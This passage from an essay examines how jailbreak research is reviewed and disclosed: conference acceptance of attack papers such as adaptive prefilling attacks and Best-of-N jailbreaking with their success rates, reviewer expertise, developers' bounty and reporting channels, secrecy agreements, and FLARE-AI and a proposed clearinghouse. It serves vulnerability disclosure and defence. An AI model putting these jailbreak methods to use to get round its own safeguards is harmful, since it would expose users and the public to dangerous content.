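The machine-learning conferences ask more general questions. In 2025 ICLR encouraged authors to add statements on ethics and reproducibility but didn't require them. NeurIPS required authors to fill in a checklist, which included a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Its reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. ICML required an impact statement but offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing that needed highlighting. None of the three required a threat model, though a reviewer could ask for one. SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, draws its authors and reviewers from both fields.

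The IEEE symposium's vulnerability disclosure rule assumes that the product's maker will accept a report. Makers usually accept reports of software flaws, but several large AI developers don't accept jailbreak reports through their security programmes.

### Two accepted attacks

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025), Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their method to each target. For Claude, they used prefilling, a feature that lets a customer write the opening words of the model's reply. ICLR accepted the paper, and the researchers released their code, logs and successful prompts.

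A reviewer could find this useful because it shows that a fixed attack can miss a weakness which an adapted one finds, a lesson that applies to almost any evaluation of a model. Whether or not that lesson was new, Claude's developer could fix the particular weakness by withdrawing or restricting prefilling, the one feature the weakness depends on.

NeurIPS accepted *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) for its main conference. The attack alters a request at random, such as by shuffling letters or changing capitals, until the model answers. With 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also attacked models that take images and sound, by changing fonts, backgrounds and the speed of a recording, among other features.

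A machine-learning reviewer would probably like several things about the paper. Its method is simple and works on closed models and on several kinds of input, and its success rate seemed to follow a mathematical law, though *Escaping Alignment* has since disputed this. But acceptance alone doesn't show which of these features persuaded the reviewers, and two accepted papers are too few to show how often reviewers value them.

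A developer would want to know how many tries the attack needs. At 100 messages a day, a single user would take more than three months to send 10,000 versions of one request, giving the developer plenty of time to notice. The announcement of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding examples of a model answering forbidden questions gave the same success rate 28 times faster. If that means 28 times fewer tries, the same user would need only about four days. The developer could therefore consider the combined attack more urgent than the original, even though combining two known methods may not impress a reviewer.

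### Too few expert reviewers

How well a reviewer judges a paper also depends on whether he knows the subject, as researchers had found with image classifiers. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes how Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry spent two months attacking thirteen defences from the previous two years and broke them all. Ten of the defence papers had included attempts to design attacks against their own defence, as good practice requires, but the attacks were too weak. Most of the defences failed in the way that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described in 2018, by making gradients useless, although some of the papers argued at length that they had avoided this mistake.

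Carlini gave three causes. Evaluating a defence is hard. Authors have little reason to try seriously to break something they have spent six months building, because if they succeeded they would have nothing to publish. Each large machine-learning conference was also receiving 50 to 100 defences, too many for the qualified reviewers available, so a few weak papers would get in by luck.

His point about luck is easy to check with a simple model. If each of $r$ reviewers has a chance $e$ of being an expert, the chance that at least one of $n$ papers gets no expert at all is

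$$P = 1-\left(1-(1-e)^r\right)^n.$$

If a paper has three reviewers, each with a 70% chance of being an expert, it has a 2.7% chance of having no expert reviewer. Among 50 such papers, the chance that at least one has no expert reviewer is about 75%, and among 100 it is about 94%. A conference can lower these chances by assigning reviewers carefully. A paper without an expert reviewer may still be sound.

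Growth in submissions makes the shortage of expert reviewers worse unless the number of experts grows too. Paper Copilot counted 7,304 submissions to ICLR in 2024 and 11,672 in 2025, an increase of 60%, while the acceptance rate stayed at about 31%. These figures cover every subject, so they don't show how many of the papers were about jailbreaks. In the example, if the share of experts among reviewers fell from 70% to 60%, the chance that a paper gets no expert reviewer would rise from 2.7% to 6.4%.

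Attack papers need expert reviewers too, especially when they claim to beat earlier attacks. The paper on Generation Exploitation appeared at ICLR in 2024 with a comparison between attacks that were given different numbers of tries, which Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised. The reviewers either missed this difference or didn't consider it a reason to reject the paper.

Reviewers also have not agreed on limits to what an attacker may do. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers who study language models often let the attacker even retrain the model.

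Carlini also complained that, in his experience, reviewers wanted a defence to work very well under every threat model, although almost any paper that claimed this was wrong. He said that good papers with a narrower and more realistic threat model never got accepted, and he preferred modest work done well. This was one prominent researcher's impression of how defence papers were reviewed more than six years ago, but the same preference among reviewers could also lead jailbreak researchers to test one trick on many models when they might learn more from studying one product carefully.

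ICLR has tried to improve reviews by giving some reviewers AI-generated feedback on their drafts. In a blind comparison, machine-learning researchers judged that the feedback had improved the review in 89% of cases. Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words, and they and the authors wrote longer replies to each other. There was no statistically significant difference in which papers ICLR accepted, though the organisers' aim was to improve the discussion. The trial gives no reason to think that clearer reviews make up for missing expertise.

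### Where to report a jailbreak

A researcher who wants a jailbreak fixed has to go to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in their August 2026 essay on disclosure that, of five large developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both ran bounty programmes that paid for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

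| Developer | What it offered in August 2026 | Main conditions or problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty programme for CBRN jailbreaks | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, CBRN | A bounty programme | The same, and the secrecy continues after the company has fixed the jailbreak |
| Anthropic, hacking | A programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5, open to anyone | No payment; the researcher agrees the date of publication with the company and may tell other developers |
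| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Its security programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address for safety problems | Its security programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no concrete way to report one | It excludes jailbreaks from reports of security flaws |

The companies that exclude jailbreaks still accept reports of stolen company data, access to other people's accounts and faulty logins. They might therefore accept an injection that made an assistant leak a customer's mail, but they would reject a prompt that got the same assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent.

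Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers reporting tools inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides have some evidence. Anthropic had a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report within three weeks, but UK AISI keeps finding new universal jailbreaks after developers fix the old ones. Even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix, a report is still worth accepting, because the developer may be able to block the particular attack in the meantime.

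A better reason for excluding jailbreaks might be their number. If a harmless role-play scene counted as a security flaw, a company could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook a serious one. But it could accept only jailbreaks above a published level of severity instead of excluding them all.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A user can also fill in a legal form explaining why the content breaks the law in their country, with no guarantee of action. Neither tool has a place to explain how the user got the answer, which an engineer would need to know to block the method.

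In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply and had no way to know whether the company had acted on his email. Gleave has far better contacts because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

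Both accounts come from people who would gain from a better system, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models. Others can check what they say about the companies' rules more easily than what they say about their private dealings with the companies.

They also cite a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose outside experts grade developers' safety practices. In summer 2026 the experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades are weak evidence of how well a company handles reports, because the category covers more than reporting channels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade, although only OpenAI runs a bounty for jailbreaks.

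Developers may leave reports unanswered for legal reasons. In 2024 legal scholars warned that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from recording risks, since the records might help prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that developers think about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later withdrew some of its support after public criticism. But this doesn't show that fear of lawsuits explains any particular unanswered email. Ignoring reports might even increase the legal risk, because the sender keeps a copy and a court might think worse of a company that had received a warning and done nothing.

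### Secrecy agreements and hidden grades

Some secrecy about a dangerous jailbreak is reasonable until the developer has blocked it. Researchers who found software flaws traditionally agreed to stay silent for a few months while the maker prepared a fix, though they could tell other affected companies privately.

The CBRN bounties restrict publication more than the IEEE symposium's guidance, which would normally let an author publish after 45 to 90 days. OpenAI's secrecy agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from discussing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it gives express consent. A researcher who takes a jailbreak to one of these bounties may therefore be unable to publish a paper on it at all, however useful its general lesson.

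Secrecy agreements also make it unclear whether an independent researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Developers can share findings more easily because the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Hughes and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used the Forum to tell other developers about their Best-of-N attack before they published.

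Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote critical comments on the discussion site Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from someone interested in the work but reluctant to sign. We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled people stay away. The problem is clearer when a submission is rejected, because the participant can't appeal and still can't ask anyone outside to look at it.

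Developers grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Anthropic has published its CJS scale, but it covers only hacking. Companies also disagree about severity, so a finding that one considers very severe may hardly interest another. Developers have a reason to give low grades, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Conference authors can read the reasons for a rejection and send the paper to another conference, but a researcher whose jailbreak scores poorly in a bounty may be unable to do either.

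### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Anybody can use this open-source system to report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. It sends each report to everyone who needs it, so a researcher who finds a flaw in six companies' models only has to fill in one form.

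FLARE-AI's designers first examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified problems including hard-to-find reporting pages, unclear rules about what belongs in a report, and poor coordination among recipients. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them, so it can't yet require unwilling developers to read reports.

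One of its routes leads to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports enter through the centre's existing system, VINCE. Specialists in software flaws and in AI incidents review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a number in the CVE catalogue and publish a note about it.

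EchoLeak suited a CVE entry because it was a single fault in one product. A jailbreak that works on a dozen models and survives rewording is harder to describe in one entry, and it is harder to decide when it is fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider FLARE-AI an early step towards a larger body, a clearinghouse independent of the developers. It would check who was submitting, grade jailbreaks by one set of criteria and notify all affected developers and the relevant parts of government at the same time. Each jailbreak would stay secret long enough for a fix, after which the researcher could publish and would receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

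They don't want developers to wait for it. In the meantime, they ask for secrecy agreements that end after a fix or a fixed period and let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. They also want bounties open all year, published grading criteria with an appeal to an outside expert, and regular sharing of jailbreak data among developers.

The clearinghouse would have its own problems. A jailbreak that affects several developers stays dangerous until the slowest has blocked it. If four developers each had an independent 80% chance of finishing within 60 days, all four would do so only about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). Otherwise, the clearinghouse would have to extend the secrecy or publish while some users were still at risk. For an open-weight model, waiting would only give developers time to protect their own services. A central collection of working jailbreaks for the most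 dangerous subjects would also be a valuable target for thieves.

Publishing how long each company took to fix its product would probably put more pressure on slow developers than any grade. It would also give conference reviewers an independent record, which they now lack, that an attack worked on a real product before the developer fixed it.

### A finding for each group

*From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack that developers should want to hear about but that a conference would probably reject. The researcher had written a program that generates artificial conversations for safety research and planned to publish the code. A few hours of changes turned the program's main prompt into a template that would take any harmful request. The researcher tried the template on 23 models, using 179 requests about hacking and weapons,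 including chemical and biological weapons, found it highly effective on several models, and then kept the prompt private.

A developer who received that prompt could start building a filter from examples of it, and would care how broadly it works and how easy it is to use, even if the idea wasn't new. Conference reviewers would have trouble checking the claim without the prompt, and some would object that a template for harmful requests is a known kind of attack. Finding out why one prompt works on so many models might satisfy them, but it would take much longer than a few hours.

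Carlini and his colleagues' work on the thirteen defences is close to the reverse. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020 even though it identified no new way for a defence to fail, which shows that reviewers don't always insist on novelty. The paper was valuable because it corrected published claims that other researchers might have relied on. A company's bounty programme would have rejected it because it didn't show that any of the company's products was at risk. But a developer about to build one of those defences into a product would have had good reason to read it.
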